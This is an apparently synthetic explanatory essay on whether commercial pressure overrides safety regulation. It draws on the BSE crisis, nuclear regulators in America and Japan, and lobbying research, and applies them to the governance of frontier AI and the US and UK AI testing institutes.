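# Economic Pressure and AI Safety Rules: Why Commercial Interests Often Prevail in Government Decisions, and Whether They Will for Advanced AI

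## What the argument claims, and how to tell when it is true

Governments make rules to keep products, workplaces and industries from hurting people. They also depend on those industries for jobs, tax revenue and exports, and a rule that prevents harm nearly always costs somebody money. Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) policy argue that when safety and money conflicted in the past, officials mostly chose money. Officials delayed rules, weakened them or never wrote them, and acted only after people had died, according to this argument. These writers conclude that officials will treat the dangers of advanced AI the same way, because companies are investing heavily in AI and governments want the growth it may bring.

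The argument contains four claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is historical, that economic interests have usually prevailed over safety. Famous disasters alone cannot establish this, because we also need to count the cases where safety won, which are easy to miss because disaster usually did not follow. The second is causal, that economic interests prevailed because of identifiable pressures on officials. Testing it requires documents, dates and comparisons with places where those pressures were absent. The third is a forecast that the same pressures will prevail for advanced AI. It could be wrong even if the history is right, because AI may differ from asbestos or beef in ways that matter. The fourth is a value judgment about whether economic interests should prevail. A country that accepts some extra risk in return for a large benefit may be choosing well, and historical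 evidence cannot prove otherwise.

Researchers who study regulation have names for the pressures in the causal claim. Interests are *concentrated* when a few parties each have much at stake, and *diffuse* when many people each have a little. A chemical firm facing a ban will hire lawyers, but most of the million people who would breathe slightly cleaner air will not. *Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it ought to control. *Structural power* is the influence a firm has because government depends on its investment, even if the firm never lobbies. *Regulatory competition* occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep business that could go elsewhere. A public body has a *dual mandate* when it must both promote an industry and police its risks.

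### How a government makes a safety rule

A *safety rule* is a binding requirement meant to reduce the chance or scale of harm from a product or activity. The American federal process, which starts with a warning, is a convenient example because most of its steps are documented. An agency can act only where Congress has given it authority. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists new data, accidents, lawsuits, presidential directives and petitions as possible prompts for a rule. A company can file a petition as easily as a victims' group can. Agencies have more problems than their staff can handle, so economic considerations can influence which ones they take up, before anyone drafts a rule. A *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm that puts a neglected risk on the political agenda, can move a problem to the top of an agency's priorities.

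Then the agency gathers evidence. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, staff use this stage to collect data on how a hazard injures people, what protection would cost, and whether firms could install it. OSHA's 2012 flow chart, *The Rulemaking Process*, allows 12 to 36 months for this.

Drafting takes another 12 to 36 months. OSHA writes a preliminary economic analysis, talks to the firms and workers concerned and examines the burden on small businesses. For any rule that the White House classes as significant, an agency must also do a *cost-benefit analysis*, a formal comparison, in money, of what the rule would cost and what harm it would prevent. The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. Its review generally ends within 90 days, with one possible extension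 of 30, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Most statutes give the decision to the head of the agency, not the White House. But OIRA's officials have real influence because they advise the president, for whom agency heads work, according to *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

Once the agency publishes its proposal, anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must base its decision on the data and arguments in the record, not on the number of letters for and against. This helps whoever can supply good data, which for compliance costs is normally the industry. Dudley, in *Engaging in Regulation*, finds that outside parties have a chance to take part at every stage, from first scoping to publication.

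The agency then issues, changes or abandons the rule, and a significant final rule goes through White House review a second time. Congress can still cancel the rule, as it did with OSHA's rule on ergonomics, and opponents can sue. A rule can also lose its force during enforcement, with little publicity. Legislators can restrict the money for enforcement, and the agency can write lenient guidance or later withdraw the rule. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Trust but Verify*, that a year after California passed its law on advanced AI, much still depends on how officials put it into practice.

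Rulemaking is slow, so a six-year wait means little until one knows the agency's ordinary pace. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 58 significant OSHA standards from 1981 to 2010. They took seven years and nine months on average, and ranged from 15 months to about 19 years. The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed blamed extra procedural steps, shifting priorities and strict judicial review. Nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about four years and seven months. This suggests that OSHA could have avoided some of the delay in the others, although Congress had also excused the agency from certain steps for at least three of the nine. Other agencies move faster. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a count by the consumer group Public Citizen, which put the average for economically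 significant rules at about two and a half years, and at almost four for the Environmental Protection Agency.

### What counts as an override

An *override* happens when a government drops, delays, weakens, makes voluntary or fails to enforce a safety measure that its officials had grounds to adopt, and does so for economic reasons. Anyone who alleges one has to show four things:

1. Officials had evidence of the risk at the time, and not merely with hindsight.
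2. A measure was available. They had the legal power to act and a workable design, such as a finished draft or another country's rule.
3. The government dropped that measure, delayed it beyond the normal pace, weakened it, made it voluntary or left it unenforced.
4. The reasons were economic, and something besides the outcome shows it: minutes, letters, testimony, a draft that changed after a meeting.

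This list is modelled on a stricter test for regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To show capture under that test, a scholar must give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss made the test strict because they think scholars diagnose capture too freely. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new federal railway commission alone, since it would come round to the railways' view in time. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the railways to capture the commission, but historians have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Carpenter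 and Moss also cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every policy redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some.

A minister who shelves a rule because he fears unemployment has overridden it, even if no firm lobbied him. The test also avoids part of a difficulty that Engstrom (2013) raises about capture, which is that one must first say what the public interest is. It compares the decision only with what the officials themselves had concluded or what the statute told them to achieve, a benchmark that Carpenter proposed in an essay for ProMarket. It does not remove Engstrom's other difficulty, since one still has to judge whether the measure would have gone ahead without the economic pressure.

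Officials can also drop a rule for innocent reasons. For example, they may have reasonably concluded that its costs outweighed the harm it would prevent. An override occurs when a measure meets the officials' own standard and they drop it anyway because an exporter complained or a factory might close. The distinction is blurry because whoever chooses the numbers can bias the comparison.

Officials may also have honestly doubted the risk. Private papers from the time are the best evidence of this, and it helps to know whether the doubters funded research that could settle the question or only cited the uncertainty. Some officials dislike regulation itself and would have opposed the rule even if it had cost nothing. Many decisions mix these motives with economic ones, so overrides, like capture in Carpenter and Moss's account, are a matter of degree.

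Commercial interests do not always favour weaker rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American AI companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, reduce their commercial advantage. A company's support for a rule is no better evidence about the rule's merits than its opposition would be.

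### Frontier models and the rules for them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft letters, so a regulator cannot judge its dangers from a single intended use. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, models that help small groups make biological weapons in the medium term, and systems that people cannot control in the long term.

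Rules aimed at the gravest of these harms already exist in some American states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, a New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview for companies. Federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Three bills before Congress would change that, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The strictest would require *pre-release review*, meaning government testing of a model before its developer can release it. None of the bills includes *preemption* of stronger state laws, in which a federal law or order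 displaces state laws on the same matter. Google asked for preemption in 2025.

The United States has already used a blunter tool, and the case is a good one for trying out the test. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. They had named a risk and then withdrawn a measure already in force, but the case remains unproven because outsiders know too little about the negotiations to tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or officials had worried about the commercial damage.

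China more clearly weakened its rules, though its reasons are equally uncertain. According to Abiri, its 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required every service to get a licence in advance. The final version that July dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and content controls. Anyone can confirm the change by comparing the two texts, but scholars have to infer the motive from public messaging because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

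### Who makes the argument about AI, and who disputes it

Abiri's article is among the fullest statements of the argument. He criticizes the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race for AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He thinks it persists because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories, and people tend to see any contest as one in which a rival's gain is their own loss. Only part of that explanation is economic. His evidence is mostly statements by politicians and companies, which show how common the reasoning is but not how often it decided the outcome. The reasoning did not prevail in one of his own examples, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but Congress did not enact.

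*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar charge about American export controls on the chips that train AI models. It argues that the controls began as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries and gradually became a matter of bargaining over industrial competitiveness. Its main example is the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's powerful H200-class chips in return for a share of the revenue.

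Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, written for the Indian think tank Takshashila, tries to explain why the pattern is hard to reverse with a diagram of causes that reinforce one another. Fear of rival states leads a government to support its AI industry, investment follows, capabilities rise, and the rivals grow more afraid. The same fear makes governments unwilling to sign binding agreements, and weak agreements reassure nobody. The diagram includes one corrective, the "Lagging Brake": harm becomes visible, the public demands oversight, and regulation follows. Regulation comes late because harms surface slowly, and lobbying, which grows with investment, weakens it further. The diagram is a hypothesis, and Reddy provides no measurements for it.

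Economic pressure may not be the only cause. In November 2023 Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit"; by early 2025 its successor in Paris was the "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists changes of government and competing priorities as possible explanations for this shift, alongside a sharper sense of competition. President Trump's reasons for rescinding his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025 are also unclear. He called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, which fits economic worry, rivalry with China and dislike of regulation about equally well.

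Critics of the argument make three replies. The first is that the pattern depends on conditions. Studies in Carpenter and Moss's book found industry influence far from complete in each of the American agencies they examined, from the drug regulator to the Department of Transportation. In the closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture varies in degree and kind from one agency to the next. Reddy, too, says the outcome for AI is "not set in stone", and conditions in the United States have been shifting. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He added that a president who opposes binding rules can veto them, and that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

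Other critics say the argument has the history backwards, because regulators are more often too cautious than too lax and the public seldom notices the benefits it has missed. The remaining critics accept the history but say that growth sometimes ought to win. Vance argued this in Paris, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". If he is right about a particular rule, a government that drops it for the sake of growth has made the better choice, though the decision still counts as an override.

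## One ministry with two jobs: mad cow disease in Britain

Economic pressure can influence a safety decision without any company lobbying for it, if the officials who regulate an industry must also help it prosper. In Britain, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) had both jobs until 2000. It was responsible for food safety and also aimed to "improve the economic performance of the agricultural, fishing and food industries", as quoted in The Independent. With both jobs, MAFF had to decide what to do about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroyed the brains of cattle and eventually killed people who had eaten infected beef.

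Early warnings of a new hazard are nearly always ambiguous. Officials in a body with a dual mandate consider both how many people the hazard could hurt and how the news would affect sales and exports. A false alarm costs the industry money immediately, and industry leaders will complain to a minister they already know. A missed hazard may do no visible damage for years, and nobody may ever trace it to the officials who missed it. So these officials have a reason to want more proof before they act.

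Suppose a hypothetical hazard would do £1 billion of harm if it were real, and precautions would cost £50 million. Officials who weigh harm and cost equally should act once they think the hazard is 5% likely to be real. Officials who feel answerable for the industry's profits, and so count the cost twice, will wait until they think it is 10% likely. People remain exposed while officials gather the extra evidence.

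A dual mandate also hides the disagreement. When two departments disagree, they exchange letters and ministers may have to settle the matter, but officials in a single ministry can settle it privately. Times Higher Education's *Crumbs of comfort* says the public was suspicious of MAFF because its secrecy left outsiders unable to tell how it had resolved its conflicts of interest.

The mechanism weakens when officials expect the hazard itself to ruin the industry, because both jobs then call for the same precaution. Honest doubt about the risk can cause the same delays, so each British decision needs to be examined separately.

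### From the first sick cows to the export ban

Pathologists at MAFF's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified BSE in November 1986. It resembled scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep that had apparently not infected people in some two centuries of exposure. In December Raymond Bradley, the laboratory's head of pathology, warned colleagues that scrapie in cattle would have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for humans. For the first half of 1987 managers restricted what staff could tell outside vets, which slowed the discovery of further cases.

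Ministers first heard of the disease on 5 June 1987, according to The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE*. Soon afterwards the head of MAFF's Animal Health Division warned a junior minister that alarm could lead other countries to ban British cattle, semen and embryos. The only action he recommended was trying to keep publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist". The memo is good evidence of an economic motive, but it does not establish that this motive overrode a ban, because nobody yet knew what caused the disease. Officials could have ordered farmers and vets to report cases, but did not do so until June 1988. That delay may be a minor override, though officials also doubted that the disease was serious.

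By December 1987 John Wilesmith, a MAFF epidemiologist, had concluded that cattle were catching BSE from meat-and-bone meal, a protein supplement made from the remains of other animals. MAFF banned the feeding of such protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. The ban was quick for a new rule and went against the feed trade, so it was the opposite of an override. But MAFF also gave firms about five weeks to use up their stocks, and this concession counts as one because officials had already concluded that the feed was spreading the disease. They also overlooked the risk of contamination in mills that made cattle feed on the same machinery as pig and poultry feed, which could still contain the protein. A cow could catch BSE from a peppercorn-sized amount of infected tissue, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed it.

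The delay over sick animals is a stronger candidate. Until August 1988 farmers could sell visibly ill cattle for people to eat. In February officials had proposed that the government destroy these animals and compensate the owners. The minister, John MacGregor, hesitated, partly because of the cost of compensation. MAFF instead consulted the government's chief medical officer, who advised it to appoint a group of experts under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. The group recommended destroying the animals as soon as it met, in June. Officials had identified a possible danger to people and proposed a workable measure, but the government took about six months to put it into effect, partly to save money. The case is not certain because MacGregor also doubted whether the risk justified the measure.

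Southwood's working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the caveat. In *MAFF hears what it wants to hear* (Times Higher Education), a critic objected that none of the members had published research on the spread of such diseases, so much of their information would have come from MAFF itself. If so, the group could not be a fully independent check.

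Southwood's group had suggested keeping certain cattle offal out of baby food, but MAFF went further. In June 1989 it announced a ban on brain, spinal cord and several other organs in all human food, which took effect that November. A ministry that simply put farmers first would not have volunteered this. But enforcement was weak. As late as 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. Davies, in *Food Safety and Standards in the UK*, attributes the poor enforcement partly to the fashion for "light touch" regulation, and adds that inspectors never really understood that the measures mattered. The weak enforcement meets part of the override test, but it came from a mixture of ideology and disbelief in the risk, and fear for beef sales was at most one of the causes.

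In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species. Some schools stopped serving beef. John Gummer, by then the agriculture minister, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer declared beef safe. Reassurance is not a safety rule, so it does not count as an override, although it probably made the offal ban harder to enforce. The chief medical officer worked for the health department, which had no duty to promote beef, so a dual mandate cannot fully explain the reassurance.

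On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Within a week the European Union had banned British beef exports worldwide, the outcome officials had feared since 1987. The new form of CJD killed 178 people in Britain, and the authorities slaughtered more than four million cattle to contain BSE. The Independent reported an estimate that the crisis cost the country nearly £1 billion in the following year, although subsidies and changed shopping habits made the job losses smaller than forecast. Lang, a professor of food policy, put the total at £6 billion but did not show how he reached that figure. Some countries kept their bans on British beef until 2019.

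### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The Labour government that took office in 1997 appointed a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. The inquiry's report is the best source on the officials' motives, because the inquiry could question them and read their files. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), it was "not MAFF's policy to lean in favour of the agricultural producers", and the government did not lie. Ministers and officials thought the risk to people was remote and worried that the public would overreact. These findings contradict the claim that officials knew beef was dangerous and protected farmers anyway. The report concluded that most of those responsible emerged "with credit" and that their measures were sensible, though often late and badly enforced.

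The inquiry did find serious faults. It called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the government had told neither the public nor the people enforcing the precautions that BSE might endanger humans. *Whitehall condemned over BSE*, a newspaper account, quoted the report's description of the official approach as one "whose object was sedation". The Independent quoted another passage, which said of those in authority that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Because they did not believe in the danger, they did not insist that anyone carry out their precautions properly.

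Davies still blames the dual mandate, calling the failure to separate public protection from industry promotion "the fundamental problem". MAFF's former chief vet, Keith Meldrum, insisted that anyone who thought policy had favoured farming "would be wrong", according to Farmers Weekly's *Second document held back from BSE Inquiry*. The inquiry's finding about policy supports him, but it concerns what MAFF set out to do. Officials can sincerely believe that a risk is remote partly because the alternative would be so expensive for the industry in their care, and no document can show whether that happened at MAFF.

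Some of the secrecy looks more like scientists guarding their territory than a response to commercial pressure. Roy Anderson, an Oxford epidemiologist, complained that MAFF had repeatedly refused him its data, and he thought that better access might have prevented nearly a quarter of the cattle cases. Times Higher Education's *Too secret...too late* reports that he blamed the veterinary laboratory more than ministers' offices, and that he was still struggling for access in 1997, under a new government. The dual mandate probably made officials slower and quieter in 1987 and 1988, when exports and costs appear in the documents. It explains much less of what happened after 1989, when the main problem was that almost nobody in authority believed in the danger.

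### Nuclear regulators in America and Japan

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission also had two legal duties, to encourage civilian nuclear power and to license reactors. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it was neglecting its environmental duties. The commission then held long hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and some of its own experts testified that the evidence for its standards was weak. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled licensing, and another agency handled research and promotion.

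The regulators kept many of the same staff and habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. Later critics accused the regulator of the opposite fault, making reactors needlessly expensive. Whichever criticism is right, dividing the agency did not quickly change how its staff thought.

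Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

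The Fukushima commission's evidence fits the override test better than the BSE evidence does. Regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. They also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for one, but gave it no specific instructions. The commission found that TEPCO resisted new rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. It thought the regulator's place inside a pro-nuclear ministry had made matters worse, and warned that changing names and replacing people would not be enough to solve the problem. Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building.

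### Did separating the jobs work?

Britain split the jobs as well. Before the inquiry reported, the government had proposed an independent food regulator. Tony Blair wrote in the UK Government's *The Food Standards Agency* that the aim was to end "the old climate of secrecy and suspicion". *Food safety*, published in a medical journal, had already made the case for such a regulator, arguing that ministers' reassurances now looked like attempts to protect profits. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, and the law lets it publish its own advice.

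That legal power addresses the failure the inquiry documented most fully. After the report came out, the agency promised never to withhold vital information about food risks, according to the trade publication Just Food. A separate regulator can also relax a rule more credibly than a ministry that promotes the industry. After 1996 Britain had kept cattle over thirty months old out of the food supply, at great expense. The agency reviewed the rule and concluded that testing the animals would protect people well enough at lower cost. It advised ministers to replace the rule, advice that would have looked like a favour to farmers if it had come from MAFF, and they did so in 2005.

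The agency could apply the lessons of BSE only in the areas it regulated. When foot and mouth disease struck British livestock in 2001, MAFF was still in charge of animal disease. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the three members of the BSE inquiry, said that the people handling the outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations, Just Food reported. Ministers can also take responsibilities away from a regulator, as they did in 2010 when they moved nutrition policy in England to the health department and most food labelling to MAFF's successor, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). Three years later Irish inspectors found horse meat in products that British shops were selling as beef, and the health and environment secretaries ordered a review of the whole supply chain, which Defra (2013) published. The scandal was mainly about fraud, but it showed that an independent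 regulator can still lack enough inspectors or a clear remit.

Nobody can say how the agency would have handled BSE, because nothing comparable has happened since. Separating the two jobs seems to have made British food policy much more open and probably made officials less inclined to wait for proof, but ministers could still influence the agency. The US Congress took the same approach in 1996, when it ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel.

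### Where the AI institutes sit

Britain and the United States have both put their AI testing bodies inside departments that exist partly to promote business. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department, which is also responsible for helping the country's AI industry grow. The American body belongs to the Commerce Department, which also licenses exports of AI chips. Neither body is a regulator, because neither can force companies to do anything. Their nearest equivalent in the BSE case is MAFF's veterinary laboratory, which received the first warning and whose managers decided who should hear about it.

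Both were called the "AI Safety Institute" until 2025. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would leave aside bias and freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the change as a way to help the economy grow and said the institute's work would continue.

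The American change went further. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called this a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. He made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The centre kept its job of testing for dangers to national security, so it acquired something close to a dual mandate of its own, in addition to the one it inherited from its department.

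CAISI's testing continued after it was renamed, so the renaming was not an override. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see what a model is capable of.

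In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The centre also seems to have had little influence when the Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's newest models that summer. Its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a dispute among presidential advisers, and that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the department to restore access. This account makes an economic motive more plausible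 but does not prove one.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, and that its $10 million annual allocation was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some work still reached the public. In October the data company Scale AI released a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the end of the published assessments resembles the restrictions at MAFF's laboratory in 1987, though it is not a proven case of commercial interests overriding safety, because the administration has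 not explained its reasons.

Britain's institute kept publishing, and in December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, and the network was not a perfect copy of a real one. The institute's staff had expected the test to last months. They gave the findings to the prime minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

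Both institutes sit inside departments focused on business, yet only the American one went quiet, so the department cannot be the main reason. In Britain, the department's two jobs of promoting business and guarding against AI's risks currently call for the same policy. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that when the government gave the institute another £120 million in October, it argued that the country would enjoy AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure could withstand AI-enabled attacks. Nobody has yet seen what the department would do if the institute's findings threatened a large investment. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new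 models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Some members of the US Congress want to separate the two jobs. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill also orders a study of moving the centre elsewhere within Commerce, and that some lawmakers have discussed another department because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. Meanwhile, the White House has planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its own direction, according to CNA's *US AI testing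 agency officials to move to White House*. This would put them closer to power without making them more independent. One alternative lawmakers have discussed is the Energy Department, but it inherited the promotional half of the old Atomic Energy Commission and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the centre there might still leave it under a dual mandate.

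## Lobbying, campaign money and access to decision-makers

Officials with a dual mandate may favour an industry without being asked, but most industries still hire lobbyists, give money to election campaigns and call people in power. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why these efforts influence some rules but not others.

### Why five firms can outweigh 300 million people

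Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five firms $100 million each and would be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. The firms would lose $500 million and the public would gain $1.5 billion, so the country would be $1 billion better off.

Suppose that a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That would be worth $20 million to each firm, so any one of the five would profit from paying for the whole campaign. An equally expensive and effective campaign for the rule would be worth $1 to each member of the public, or $300 million in all, and would cost about three cents a person. But one person's three cents would pay for only a 300-millionth of the campaign and would raise her expected gain by far less than a cent. If enough other people paid, she would get the same benefit without contributing. Even the time she would spend reading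 an article about the rule is worth more to her than the rule. So the public's campaign may never start, even though it would be worth thirty times what it cost.

The economist Mancur Olson set out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups often organize because one member gains enough to act alone, while large groups usually need compulsion or a benefit that only members receive. The theory explains trade associations better than it explains environmental groups, which many people join out of conviction. It also leaves out rich donors who pay for campaigns on the public's behalf.

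George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want in exchange for votes and money. An industry can want even a demanding rule if it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of seeking such rules, calling its safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*).

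The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the outcome depends on who bears the costs as well as who gets the benefits. When a few gain and many pay a little, as with a subsidy, the beneficiaries usually get their way quietly, a pattern he called client politics. Most safety rules have the opposite pattern, with a few firms paying and many people gaining a little. Olson's logic implies that such rules should hardly ever pass, yet Congress passed many in the 1960s and 1970s, including rules on car safety and clean air. Wilson credited "policy entrepreneurs", such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who dramatized the danger and made voters care.

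Sam Peltzman added votes to Stigler's theory in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976). A politician who gives an industry everything it wants will lose the support of the people who pay for it. Let *x* be the relief he grants the industry, S(*x*) the support this gains him and V(*x*) the support it loses him among voters. He does best to stop where S′(*x*) = V′(*x*), the point at which one more dollar of relief would lose him as much support as it gained. In the example, he might pass a weaker rule that costs each firm $60 million and is still worth $4 to each member of the public. If hardly anyone has heard of the rule, V barely rises with *x* and the firms get nearly everything they want. After a scandal, V rises steeply and they get little. Peltzman also expected regulators to favour producers in recessions and consumers in booms.

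### Testing the theory

The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the richest tenth, and recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the change. They then checked whether the government had made the change within four years. When they put all three influences in one statistical model, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent opinion, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for middle-income opinion. Business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups.

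Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between the rich and the middle. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the method could miss real influence by average citizens, partly because the two groups' opinions are so alike. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. These criticisms do less to weaken the finding on interest groups, which matters more for safety rules. But the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. It also covered only questions that pollsters had asked, and Peltzman's theory implies that industry does best on matters too obscure for a poll.

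For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists about their most recent issue, then followed the resulting 98 issues for four years through more than 300 interviews. The side with more money won only about half the time. Support from senior officials predicted success much better than money did. Policy did not change at all on about six issues in ten.

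Money may still influence policy despite this result. Existing policy already reflects the money and influence of earlier years, so a rich industry that likes current policy can win by preventing change. Wealthy organizations also worked for both sides in many of the disputes. For AI, the finding suggests that federal inaction is the most likely outcome regardless of spending, and that this favours developers who do not want binding rules.

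Nobody has run a comparable test on AI policy. The closest work is a 2024 interview study, "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?", in which Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how capture might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials consider), thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their answers show what informed people suspected before the large election spending began, but they cannot establish that capture had happened.

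### What AI companies spend in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026. This was 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter.

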